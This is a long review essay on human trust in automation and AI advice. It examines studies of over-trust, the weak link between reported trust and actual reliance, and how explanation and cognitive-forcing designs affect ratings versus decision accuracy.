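$$\text{expected AI accuracy} > \text{expected own accuracy}$$
$$\text{actual own accuracy} > \text{actual AI accuracy}$$

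Under-trust reverses both inequalities. Researchers infer the expectations in the first condition from whether the person hands over the task, so they do not have to ask about them. They can estimate the second condition from the system's specifications and practice trials.

Okamura and Yamada tested the method on 116 people who inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm began, when its accuracy fell to 50%. People who inspected the photographs themselves were still right about 86% of the time in the storm. The program detected over-trust if a participant chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Four of the five groups then got a warning, which, depending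 on the group, was a red sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone's expression or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

Everyone saw an indicator of the drone's reliability, but the group without warnings hardly reacted to the storm. Its members inspected 15% of checkpoints themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. In the group that saw the written warning, the figure rose from 17% to 63%. This group was also significantly better than the group without warnings at telling which roads had potholes, as measured by signal detection sensitivity. Its accuracy in the storm was 72%, against 60% without warnings, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups.

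The method seems better at detecting bad choices than at detecting miscalibrated trust. Suppose a participant correctly believes that the drone is right 50% of the time in the storm, but thinks she would be right only 45% of the time herself. She chooses the drone, and the program detects over-trust, although she misjudged only her own accuracy. Another participant might expect 70% accuracy from the drone, which is 20 points too high, and 75% from himself. He inspects the road himself, and the program detects nothing.

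People may also have used the drone because it was quicker. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15, and participants had a time limit. To allow for such motives, the researchers suggest multiplying a person's accuracy by a factor for how willing that person is to do the task by hand. With a factor of 0.5, an accuracy of 86% would count as 43%. That is below the drone's 50%, so choosing the drone would no longer count as over-trust. Because the factor can change the diagnosis in this way, the researchers would have to determine it by experiment.

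The success of the written warning is also ambiguous, because participants may have realised that the drone had become unreliable, or they may just have followed a message that advised them against their choice. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some people the same warning when the drone was working well. If they also switched to manual inspection, the warning would have changed their behaviour without making their trust more accurate. Okamura and Yamada tested only over-trust, so their results do not show whether a similar message could persuade people to use a good system more.

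### Trustworthiness has more than one value

All these tests become harder when a system's trustworthiness depends on the situation. Walker and colleagues point out that a driver's trust may be well calibrated in some situations and badly calibrated in others, especially new ones. They would therefore measure a driver's experience by the range of situations she has met rather than the distance she has driven. But researchers do not agree on what a user would regard as a single situation. If they group all motorway driving together, they may miss that a driver trusts the car too much in heavy rain.

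Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Matthias Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers read about adaptive cruise control in the car's manual, then used it ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian checklist rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. However, drivers tend to forget limitations of the system that they do not encounter on the road. Their trust scores can therefore remain stable while they forget the rare situations in which they would need to intervene.

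Accuracy is only part of what makes a system trustworthy. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that people can be right or wrong about a system's competence, the soundness of its methods and the intentions of its makers. In their example, a factory worker trusts a robot not to run into him. He may assume that its designers meant to protect him when they never considered his safety. Or they may have meant to protect him but written software that does not do so consistently.

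The percentage of correct answers measures only competence. Suppose a user correctly expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, but confides in it without knowing that the company that runs it sells her conversations. Her trust would be misplaced even though she judged its accuracy correctly. Researchers could separately ask her whether the company sells users' data, which also has a correct answer, but it is much less clear what a correct rating of "benevolence" on a seven-point scale would be.

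In any of these tests, averaging across users or systems can hide opposite errors. Wischnewski and colleagues report that in some studies people overtrusted unreliable systems and undertrusted reliable ones, so averaging over both kinds of system might show almost no error. Ventura and colleagues describe calibration as whether judgements and reliance follow a system's capability under the conditions users actually meet. Testing this requires calculating the error for each user and condition before averaging.

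### Asking changes what people notice

Measuring trust in this much detail requires many questions, and asking them can affect the results, as repeated questionnaires can. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes a method that lets people give a single-item rating whenever they like, which shows more precisely which event changed their trust. But people who never think about whether to trust the system may never give a rating, and they could be the ones who rely on it least critically.

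Asking people questions about each case could increase or decrease their reliance on the system. Someone who has to estimate the chance that a diagnosis is right will probably look at it more carefully, and may notice an error she would otherwise have missed. But answering the questions also takes time and effort, and one study in Wischnewski's survey found that people relied on a system more when their workload increased.

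Researchers can check for both effects by asking for estimates on a random half of the cases and comparing decisions between the halves. If people accept wrong advice less often when they have to give an estimate first, their Brier scores reflect more attention than usual. Their trust could be much less accurate in ordinary work, when nobody asks them for estimates.

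## Do people who report more trust rely more?

Researchers try to calibrate people's trust mainly because they expect trust to affect reliance. If it does, people who report more trust in a system should tend to rely on it more. The findings conflict. Love and colleagues cite one study that found a strong relationship between reported trust and behaviour, and others in which the two clearly differed. One team coined the term "trust reliance paradox" to describe the large gap it found between the two among people using a conversational bot.

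### A weak correlation across people

Patton reviewed published correlations between trust and dependence in the first chapter of her dissertation. She searched Google Scholar and the main human-factors journals and proceedings for experiments that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence from behaviour, such as agreeing with an alarm or switching the automation on. She excluded papers that reported only accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15, which means that trust explained about 2% of the variation in dependence.

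Suppose that trust and dependence both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.15. Among people with above-average trust, about 55% would also depend on the automation more than average. If trust and dependence were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

The highest correlation comes from six people and the lowest from 18, so the range mostly reflects how much correlations vary in small samples. The average is more reliable, but about half of its weight comes from a 2020 publication by Chien and colleagues, which supplied five of the 25 correlations in Patton's table. Without that publication, the weighted average falls to about 0.10. The review may also miss some weak results. One paper reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance on an alarm's silence, but gave no figure for compliance because that correlation was not significant.

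Most of these experiments used alarms and other older automation. Spillner and colleagues found a somewhat higher but still weak correlation of 0.25 for AI advice.

### Watching the system

People who trust a system should feel less need to check on it, so Patton also reviewed how trust relates to monitoring, or how much people look at the automation or the data behind it. The average correlation was −0.14, but it became −0.31 when she left out a study in which participants had to click to see more information, which takes more effort than a glance. At −0.31, trust explains nearly 10% of the variance in monitoring, and Patton suggests monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

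The evidence for this is thin. The figure of −0.31 averages three correlations from only two studies, one with 35 people and one with six. People also look away from a system for reasons other than trust. In one experiment that Patton describes, participants looked at the automated task less when they had more to do, although their trust had not changed. In another, participants looked at it less even though their trust had fallen. Eye tracking does not interrupt the task, but researchers could easily mistake a busy operator for a trusting one.

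### What 17 pilots can show

Ranes and colleagues concluded that self-reported trust was a poor predictor of automation use. They gave aviators questionnaires on both general and current trust. In each of four trials, the aviators managed four tasks at once for about five minutes. They could switch on automation for any task themselves, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

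Neither kind of trust significantly predicted how long pilots left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted a prompt. The task and the pilots' workload mattered more. Pilots switched on automation more often for tracking a target and managing resources, which need continuous attention, and accepted more prompts when they reported a higher workload.

A sample of 17 pilots can rule out very little about how trust and use are related across people. If the sample correlation were zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.48 to 0.48. If the true correlation were 0.15, a study of this size would have about a 9% chance of detecting it, and researchers would need about 350 people for an 80% chance. Repeating the trials measures each pilot more precisely but does not add pilots. Repetition helps much more with estimating the effects of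 workload and type of task, because researchers can compare the same pilot's behaviour in different conditions.

The pilots also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have considered even 70% reliability good enough. If so, most of them probably trusted the automation enough to use it, and small differences in trust had little effect on how much they used it. The study makes a very strong link between trust and use unlikely in this setting, but it is compatible with Patton's average.

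### When the system gets better or worse

Correlations across people show whether users who trust a system more also rely on it more, but not how trust and reliance change when the system does. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also examined experiments that varied the reliability of automation. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

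The size of that ratio depends on how researchers put ratings and behaviour on a common scale, but both moved in the same direction. This can happen even when the correlation between them across people is weak. If a hospital replaces a poor diagnostic tool with a good one, all its doctors may trust and use the new tool more, even if the most trusting doctor uses it no more than her colleagues.

Trust may partly explain why use changes. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, a 2017 experiment, 88 people did a simulated flight task with a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. The rate of false alarms affected how often they complied with alarms, and statistical analysis indicated that trust linked the two. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that false alarms reduce compliance partly by lowering trust. The researchers varied the alarms, not trust itself, so something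 else that false alarms affect, such as annoyance, could have produced the same pattern.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, got a different result. They asked 80 people whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which was hard to judge because the ratio was 51 to 49. After answering, participants saw an automated system's answer and could switch to it. Over six blocks of 50 images, the system's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Every ten images, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

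Trust did not differ between the groups or change significantly over time. The switch rate rose by about two percentage points per block in the first group and fell by about three in the second. The difference between these changes was significant, though neither change was significant on its own. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust.

However, the switch rate could have followed reliability even if people never changed how they treated the advice. With two possible answers, a perfectly reliable system disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers. A system that is right half the time often disagrees with them when they are right. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time on her own, and switches in 50% of the disagreements in which she is wrong and 30% of those in which she is right.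 Her switch rate would be 36% with a system that is right half the time and 50% with a perfect one.

That 14-point difference is about as large as the changes in the experiment, which were roughly 10 and 15 points from the first block to the last. Holland and colleagues may therefore have found that neither trust nor willingness to take advice responded to reliability. They could check this by comparing switch rates separately for cases in which people's first answers were right and cases in which they were wrong.

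Nobody told participants which answers were correct, so they had little chance to notice the change in reliability. People who cannot tell that a system is failing have no reason to lower their trust or reliance. Feedback made a large difference in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), in which people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the consistently right assistant 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time.

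Feedback does not always make trust follow reliability, though. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 experiment, participants received immediate feedback on their performance. Their trust depended on how reliable the automation was at first but did not follow later changes in reliability. Their performance did follow those changes, but this is poor evidence that they adjusted how much they relied on the automation, because someone who accepted every answer would also perform better as the answers improved.

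### Trust from one problem to the next

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that trust predicts reliance. In its first experiment, 60 laypeople answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. On each of their 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then made a final decision. Afterward, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

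The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, using only problems on which the person and the AI first disagreed. They pooled the decisions made at each level of trust and calculated each level's switch rate. The correlation between trust level and switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task and the AI.

These correlations can be compatible with Patton's 0.15, because averaging many decisions removes most of the noise. Suppose people switch 30% of the time when their trust is 0, and each extra point of trust adds three percentage points, up to 60% at 10. With enough data, the average switching rates at the eleven trust levels would correlate perfectly with trust. But if people's ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only about 0.15. A correlation near 1 between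 trust and average switching rates can therefore come from an effect that barely helps to predict a person's next decision.

The averages also mix differences between people with changes within each person. Decisions at a trust level of 9 come disproportionately from people who always give high ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that pooling gives some users more weight at certain trust levels. They found similar trends when they averaged results for each user in later experiments, but most of the low-trust and high-trust groups had fewer than ten users for measuring over-reliance or under-reliance.

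Changes in one person's trust may still predict her next decision. Someone who has just seen the AI make a mistake may report less trust and then hesitate to follow it. Trust might not cause the hesitation, since both could be responses to the mistake. But the ratings reflected more than the AI's recent errors. When several methods were used to predict people's trust from their earlier interactions with the AI, the best method's estimates correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.51. Asking for ratings had little effect on behaviour. In one task, people switched in 48.6% of disagreements when they had to rate their trust and 49.9% when they did not.

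Doctors made different mistakes when their trust was very high than when it was very low. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason describe extreme trust as a bias that clouds people's judgement. Their figures do not establish this, because the same pattern could appear if trust changed only how willing doctors were to switch to the AI's diagnosis. Establishing it would require evidence that doctors were worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones (lower signal detection sensitivity) when trust was very high or very low. Srinivasan and Thomason also point out that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than its user.

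*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, reports a correlation between trust and agreement with the AI of 0.43 across all participants, but of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three groups, which saw different explanations or none. Pooling the groups could reverse the sign if those that trusted the AI more also agreed with it more, but differences between groups would have to account for more than half of the variation in trust, in agreement or in both. That is implausibly large for a change of explanation. A mistake in the analysis or in the printed signs seems more likely, so I would not count this result as evidence for or against a link between trust and reliance.

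### Could noisy measures hide a strong link?

Random error in either measure lowers a correlation. If researchers know how reliable the two measures are, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of trust} \times \text{reliability of behaviour}}}$$

Trust questionnaires usually have a reliability of at least 0.8. A reliance rate from a short experiment could easily have a reliability of only 0.5, because the rate depends partly on which cases a person happens to find difficult. With these reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of about 0.24, and Spillner's 0.25 implies about 0.40.

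Noise therefore explains some of the weak correlation, but probably not most of it. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.15 only if the reliability of the behavioural measure were about 0.11. Researchers can test this explanation by recording more decisions. If the reliability starts at 0.5, four times as many decisions should raise it to 0.8 and the observed correlation from 0.15 to about 0.19.

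A narrow range of trust also lowers the correlation between reported trust and reliance. Participants in an experiment usually all see the same system, so their trust varies less than it would if they used systems of differing quality. In ordinary life, many people who completely distrust a system never start using it. Experiments that require everyone to try the system first may miss the people whose reliance depends most on trust.

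### General questions and specific acts

Another explanation is that questionnaires measure trust too generally. Ajzen and Fishbein, whose model Lee and See adopted, argued in 1977 that an attitude predicts an act well only if both concern the same action and the same target. Someone's opinion of machines in general should then be a poor predictor of whether she will accept a particular diagnosis. Srinivasan and Thomason cite studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI advice. They asked a much more specific question just before the next problem: how much people trusted this AI to help with this task.

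Whether reported trust predicts reliance also depends on which kind of trust is measured. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in an experiment with conversational AI. Only trust in the AI's competence significantly predicted reliance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 after accounting for what people had thought before the conversation. An overall trust score that also includes warmth or good intentions could hide this relationship.

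However, even answers to specific questions can correlate weakly with reliance. In her third experiment, Patton asked participants whether they agreed that "The automation is better than me at this task". Their answers correlated with automation use at 0.17, compared with 0.12 for an ordinary trust scale.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

People who trust a system but trust themselves more have good reason to ignore it. Patton therefore subtracted people's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the automation. The 86 participants in her third experiment had to find a hostile ship among 2, 15 or 28 ships, and could switch on an aid that highlighted suspects. The table gives the correlation between each measure and how often they used the aid.

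| Measure | Correlation with use | Variation in use explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.12 | 1% |
| Self-confidence | −0.28 | 8% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | 0.32 | 10% |
| Two direct comparisons between self and automation, averaged | 0.24 | 6% |

The difference between trust and self-confidence predicts use better than trust alone, but most of its advantage comes from self-confidence. It also gives the same score to someone who rates both herself and the automation highly as to someone who rates both low. And because it combines the errors in two ratings, it can be less reliable than either of them. Patton added the direct comparisons to avoid this problem, but they predicted use less well.

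The relationship was also weaker when the task was easy. With only two ships, the difference between trust and self-confidence no longer significantly predicted use. When Patton put trust, self-confidence and the number of ships into one statistical model, only the last two predicted use. She measured trust after people had chosen whether to use the aid, so even the small correlation between trust and use may partly reflect what they learned from using it.

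People may need some trust before they will use a system at all, but then decide how often to use it for other reasons. This would fit the results of Patton's first experiment, in which about 150 students twice chose whether to switch on an automated alert. Those who never used it trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not differ between those who used it once and those who used it twice. Self-confidence differed between all three groups. If this explanation is right, a single correlation between trust and use would understate the importance of trust.

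Self-confidence may matter less when people do not have to switch a system on. Patton cites a 2019 study by Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer, in which trust, not self-confidence, affected reliance on an aid that was always present. Choosing to use an aid and agreeing with advice already on the screen are different decisions, so both results could be right.

The alternative to using a system may also be another person, and people do not always turn to the source they trust more. The graduate students interviewed by Pal and colleagues trusted human experts more than the system but avoided asking them.

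### How strong the link is

The evidence suggests that, among people using the same system, those who report more trust tend to rely on it more, but the link is weak. Observed correlations are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and allowing for noise might raise them to between 0.2 and 0.4. Even with a correlation of 0.4, a hospital that gave extra training to the more trusting half of its clinicians would miss about 37% of those who rely on the tool more than average. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor way to pick out the people most likely to rely on a system.

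The evidence that trust and reliance go together is stronger for comparisons between systems than between people, since trust and use usually both rise with a system's reliability, at least if people can tell how well it is working. Trust also seems to predict reliance from one decision to the next, but it is unclear how much of this comes from changes within the same person. To find out, researchers could subtract each person's average trust from her ratings and test whether she switches to the AI's answer more often when her trust is above her own average. Srinivasan and Thomason have 30 ratings from each participant and Holland and colleagues have 31, so both teams could do this without another experiment.

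## Do designs that win higher ratings produce better reliance?

A hospital choosing between two versions of a diagnostic tool needs to know whether doctors use the version they rate more highly better than the other. The weak correlation between trust and reliance across people can't answer this, because it measures whether more trusting people rely on a tool more. Ratings that barely predict what one doctor will do might still identify the better version. But the higher-rated version might also be the worse one, if whatever makes doctors like it also makes them less likely to notice its mistakes.

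### Rules against examples

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed early on that people can give the worse design higher ratings. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. They also saw a simulated AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, with one of two kinds of explanation. A rule-like explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, while an example-based explanation showed four photographs of meals the AI treated as similar. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a user could discover the error by comparing the churros with the examples.

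Sixty-five people saw rule-like explanations for half of the meals and example-based ones for the other half.

| | Rule-like | Example-based |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Participants who preferred this version | 63% | 37% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

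Participants trusted the AI more when it explained its answers with rules than with examples, but they accepted 52% of its wrong answers with rules and 37% with examples. They accepted its right answers about equally often with both. Signal detection sensitivity, calculated from these averages, is about 0.8 with rules and 1.1 with examples, so examples better helped participants tell right advice from wrong, even though participants trusted the AI less with them.

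It is less clear that examples led to better decisions overall. Accuracy across all the meals did not differ significantly, and the figures in the table imply it was about 73% with rules and 74% with examples. The comparison also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people remained as accurate as they were here when the AI was right and when it was wrong, the two versions would do equally well with an AI that was right about 83% of the time. With a more accurate AI, rules, the more popular version, would do better. That might not happen, because the three-point difference when the AI was right may be due to chance, but an advantage in catching errors must matter less as errors become rarer.

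Another 19 people in the same experiment saw the AI's answers without explanations. They rated their trust in the AI lower than people who saw explanations did (3.17 against 3.56) and made fewer correct decisions (68% against 74%). A designer who followed the ratings would therefore have been right to add explanations, but would have chosen the kind that made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

### A different task reverses the ratings

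Researchers often test explanations with a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real decision. Participants typically predict what the AI will answer, which shows whether they understand how it works. Buçinca and colleagues gave such a task to 183 other people, who saw each meal, its true fat content and the AI's explanation, and had to predict the AI's decision.

This time, participants trusted the AI more with examples (3.55 against 3.40), and 62% said they would rather work with that version. They predicted correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

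The researchers think people paid more attention to explanations in one task than in the other. Participants had to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they could judge a meal without reading the explanation. The researchers then asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the decision task. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy task, perhaps because having to talk about the explanations made them read them. But the 11 were mostly graduate students, so they may have had other reasons.

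If attention explains the reversal, where a company collects ratings could determine which design it chooses. Clinicians might prefer one version at a product demonstration, where they have time to study each explanation, and the other on a busy ward.

### Making people think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to make people pay attention to an AI's advice during a real decision. The designs used cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause can interrupt a doctor's first impression. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. One forcing design required a first answer before the advice appeared, another showed the advice only if the participant clicked a button, and a third made participants wait 30 seconds for it. Two simpler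 designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases.

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient chosen, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
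| Would like to use it frequently, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve accuracy over all cases. When the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often. That alone would have added almost five points to their overall accuracy, but it rose by only one, so they must have done about five points worse when the AI was right.

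Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings point that way, but those for forcing designs and simple explanations differed significantly only on complexity. The main evidence is that participants who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. These correlations combine differences between designs with differences between people. Someone who readily trusts any AI would give high ratings and accept wrong advice whichever design they used, so the correlations could arise even if every design were equally popular.

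Later researchers describe the trade-off more strongly. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, stricter forcing improved decisions but made the system less usable. The 2021 results support the more modest claim that forcing makes a system seem more complicated and reduces one kind of error.

The dislike of forcing was clearer among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. In the half of participants with more of this trait, forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%, but trust also fell, from 3.89 to 3.56. In the other half, trust was 3.93 with both kinds of design, and over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The people who gained most from forcing may have liked it least, but the researchers tested each half separately, which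 cannot show that the halves really differed.

### Five experiments from 2026

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied whether it matters that an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles alone, then showed them a simulated AI's answers, each labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and let them revise their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. Its confidence was well calibrated on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one) and reversed on seven.

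Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with calibrated confidence, compared with 2 points when the confidence was miscalibrated. Yet they rated the calibrated advice as only slightly more useful, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. The gap in ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was about five times as large, with averages of 2.48 and 1.87. A developer seeking higher ratings would therefore do better to make the AI sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

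The experiment compares pieces of advice within one system, not two systems. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the 20-point gain may come from which puzzles had calibrated labels. Even so, a designer who saw only the two usefulness ratings would have had little reason to suspect such a large difference in performance.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that users could correct. A concept bottleneck model detects features that people can name, such as a bird's striped chest, and then bases its answer on those features alone. In the interactive version, users could change a feature the model had got wrong and see how its answer changed. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 people identified sparrows. Each person saw ten items,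 and the model was wrong on two.

Unaided participants identified 73% of the sparrows correctly. Accuracy was 79% with the model's answer alone, 82% with its features as well and 83% with the interactive version, but these three figures did not differ significantly. About a third of the interactive group never changed a feature. The rest were 86% accurate, significantly better than participants given the answer alone. They may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole benefit, because excluding participants who never changed a feature did not improve results in the email task.

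Overall trust did not differ significantly between the versions in either task. The exception among the eight questionnaire items was "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user", which people who had used the interactive features agreed with less, in both tasks, than people who saw only the model's answer. Yet the statement was true on average. The model was right on 80% of items, while unaided participants were right on 73% of sparrows and 76% of emails. People who had used the interactive features gave this item lower ratings even in the sparrow task, where they made the best decisions with the model.

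In a hiring experiment, participants' ratings of an algorithm reflected one change to it but not another. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, used 2022 data from 218 people who rated how well six job applicants suited a position, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant saw the applicants' CVs and the algorithm's scores, which were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the others. Participants trusted the algorithm more when it was accurate (2.97 against 2.53 out of 5), and their own ratings were closer to its accurate scores (about 15 points away on average) than to its inaccurate ones (27 points). The second result alone does not show that people noticed the errors, since someone who ignored the scores would also end up further from the inaccurate ones, but the lower trust suggests that many did.

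Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how each qualification had affected the score. The charts contained clues to the errors. For example, one applicant's final grade appeared as a strong disadvantage although the CV showed it was above average. People who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58) but did not report trusting it more. They still stayed closer to its inaccurate scores than people without charts did, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown. The effect was small (a correlation of −0.17 between having explanations and distance from the wrong scores).

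Sometimes a new design changes neither ratings nor behaviour. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) taught 360 people to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones with an AI's help. About half of them could change a mushroom's features and see how the AI's prediction responded, while the others saw a fixed chart. Participants then chose whether to classify each of 20 new mushrooms themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. The interactive version had no significant effect on trust after training, satisfaction with the explanations, or how often people handed decisions to the AI.

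Abbaspour Onari and colleagues emphasise how far trust and behaviour differed. Participants tended to report trust in the AI by the end but delegated only 35% of decisions. It is hard to judge whether 35% is too low for that level of trust, because trust and delegation are measured on different scales. But participants would clearly have done better by delegating more. They misclassified about 45% of the mushrooms they judged themselves, while the AI misclassified about 20% of those they delegated. Some participants earned 15 points for a right answer and lost 25 for a wrong one. At these error rates, they would lose about 3 points on average for each mushroom they judged themselves and gain about 7 for each one they delegated.

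*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, also found no detectable effect of the design itself. In its experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars cost more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers made the AI wrong half the time. On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

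Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have competing effects. Explanations make the AI seem more transparent, which is directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But people who find the AI transparent also trust it more and feel less responsible for the result, and both are associated with more such switches. Most of this evidence comes from differences between participants in how transparent they found the AI, so it is more useful for understanding which people over-rely than for choosing a design. The explanations themselves correlated at about 0.1 with both trust and switches to wrong answers, and neither correlation is distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200 people.

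The table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

| Comparison | Ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations or none (Buçinca and colleagues, 2020) | Higher with explanations | More accurate with explanations |
| Rules or examples (Buçinca and colleagues, 2020) | Higher with rules | Fewer wrong answers accepted with examples |
| Forcing or simple explanations (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) | Similar trust; forcing seemed more complex | Less over-reliance with forcing, similar accuracy |
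| Calibrated or miscalibrated confidence (Fregosi and colleagues) | Slightly higher when calibrated | Much larger gain when calibrated |
| Accurate or inaccurate scores (Hunsicker and colleagues) | Higher when accurate | Followed more closely when accurate |
| Explanations or none (Hunsicker and colleagues) | Similar trust | Wrong scores followed more closely with explanations |
| Interactive features or answer alone, sparrows (Bogani and colleagues) | Similar trust | More accurate among people who used the features |
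| Interactive or fixed chart (Abbaspour Onari and colleagues) | Similar | Similar |
| Explanations or none (Matschak and colleagues) | Similar trust | Similar |

The comparison between rules and examples is the only clear case in which people trusted one design more but caught errors better with the other. More often, behaviour changed but trust hardly did. This evidence suggests that a designer who compares trust ratings is more likely to miss an important difference than to see it reversed. Nine comparisons are too few to estimate how often either happens, particularly as small effects could have gone undetected in several of the null results.

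### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Part of the explanation is that people like things that are easy to take in, which psychologists call fluency, even when more effort would help them. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues in which students thought they had learned more from passive teaching but had learned more from demanding, active classes. Cognitive forcing may have the same problem, because users feel the extra effort but not the mistakes it prevents.

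Effort does not explain every result so neatly. In the proxy task, people found the rule-like explanations more demanding and trusted them less, as this account would predict. But in the decision task, people trusted the rules more. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that participants accepted the AI's answer because the rules were too much work to check, and that an AI whose explanations required more thought may also have seemed more competent. This is possible, but if effort can either lower or raise ratings, it would be hard to predict which design people will prefer. They report no ratings of mental effort for the decision task, which would have helped to test the idea.

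People may also treat an explanation as a sign of competence without checking its content. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Stated confidence seems to have a similar effect, since Fregosi's participants valued advice more when the AI sounded sure. The hiring experiment fits this account less well, because its explanatory charts made people follow wrong scores more closely without making the algorithm seem more competent. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the charts may have made the algorithm seem more open, which they did not measure, or persuaded people by giving them a feeling of understanding.

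The most basic problem with ratings is that users cannot report errors they never noticed. Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of advice and 80 are right. With one design, a user catches 4 of the 20 errors and believes the AI was right 96% of the time. With another, she catches 12 and believes it was right 88% of the time. If her rating depends on how often the AI seemed right, she will give the second design a lower score because it helped her see more of the AI's mistakes.

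The hiring experiment offers some support for this account. After each applicant, participants said whether the algorithm's score was what they expected. Inaccurate scores lowered trust, but accuracy had no remaining effect on trust once the researchers controlled for surprise. People's trust seems to have depended on the errors they noticed. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants reported their surprise and trust at the same time, and an unfavourable impression of the algorithm could have affected both answers.

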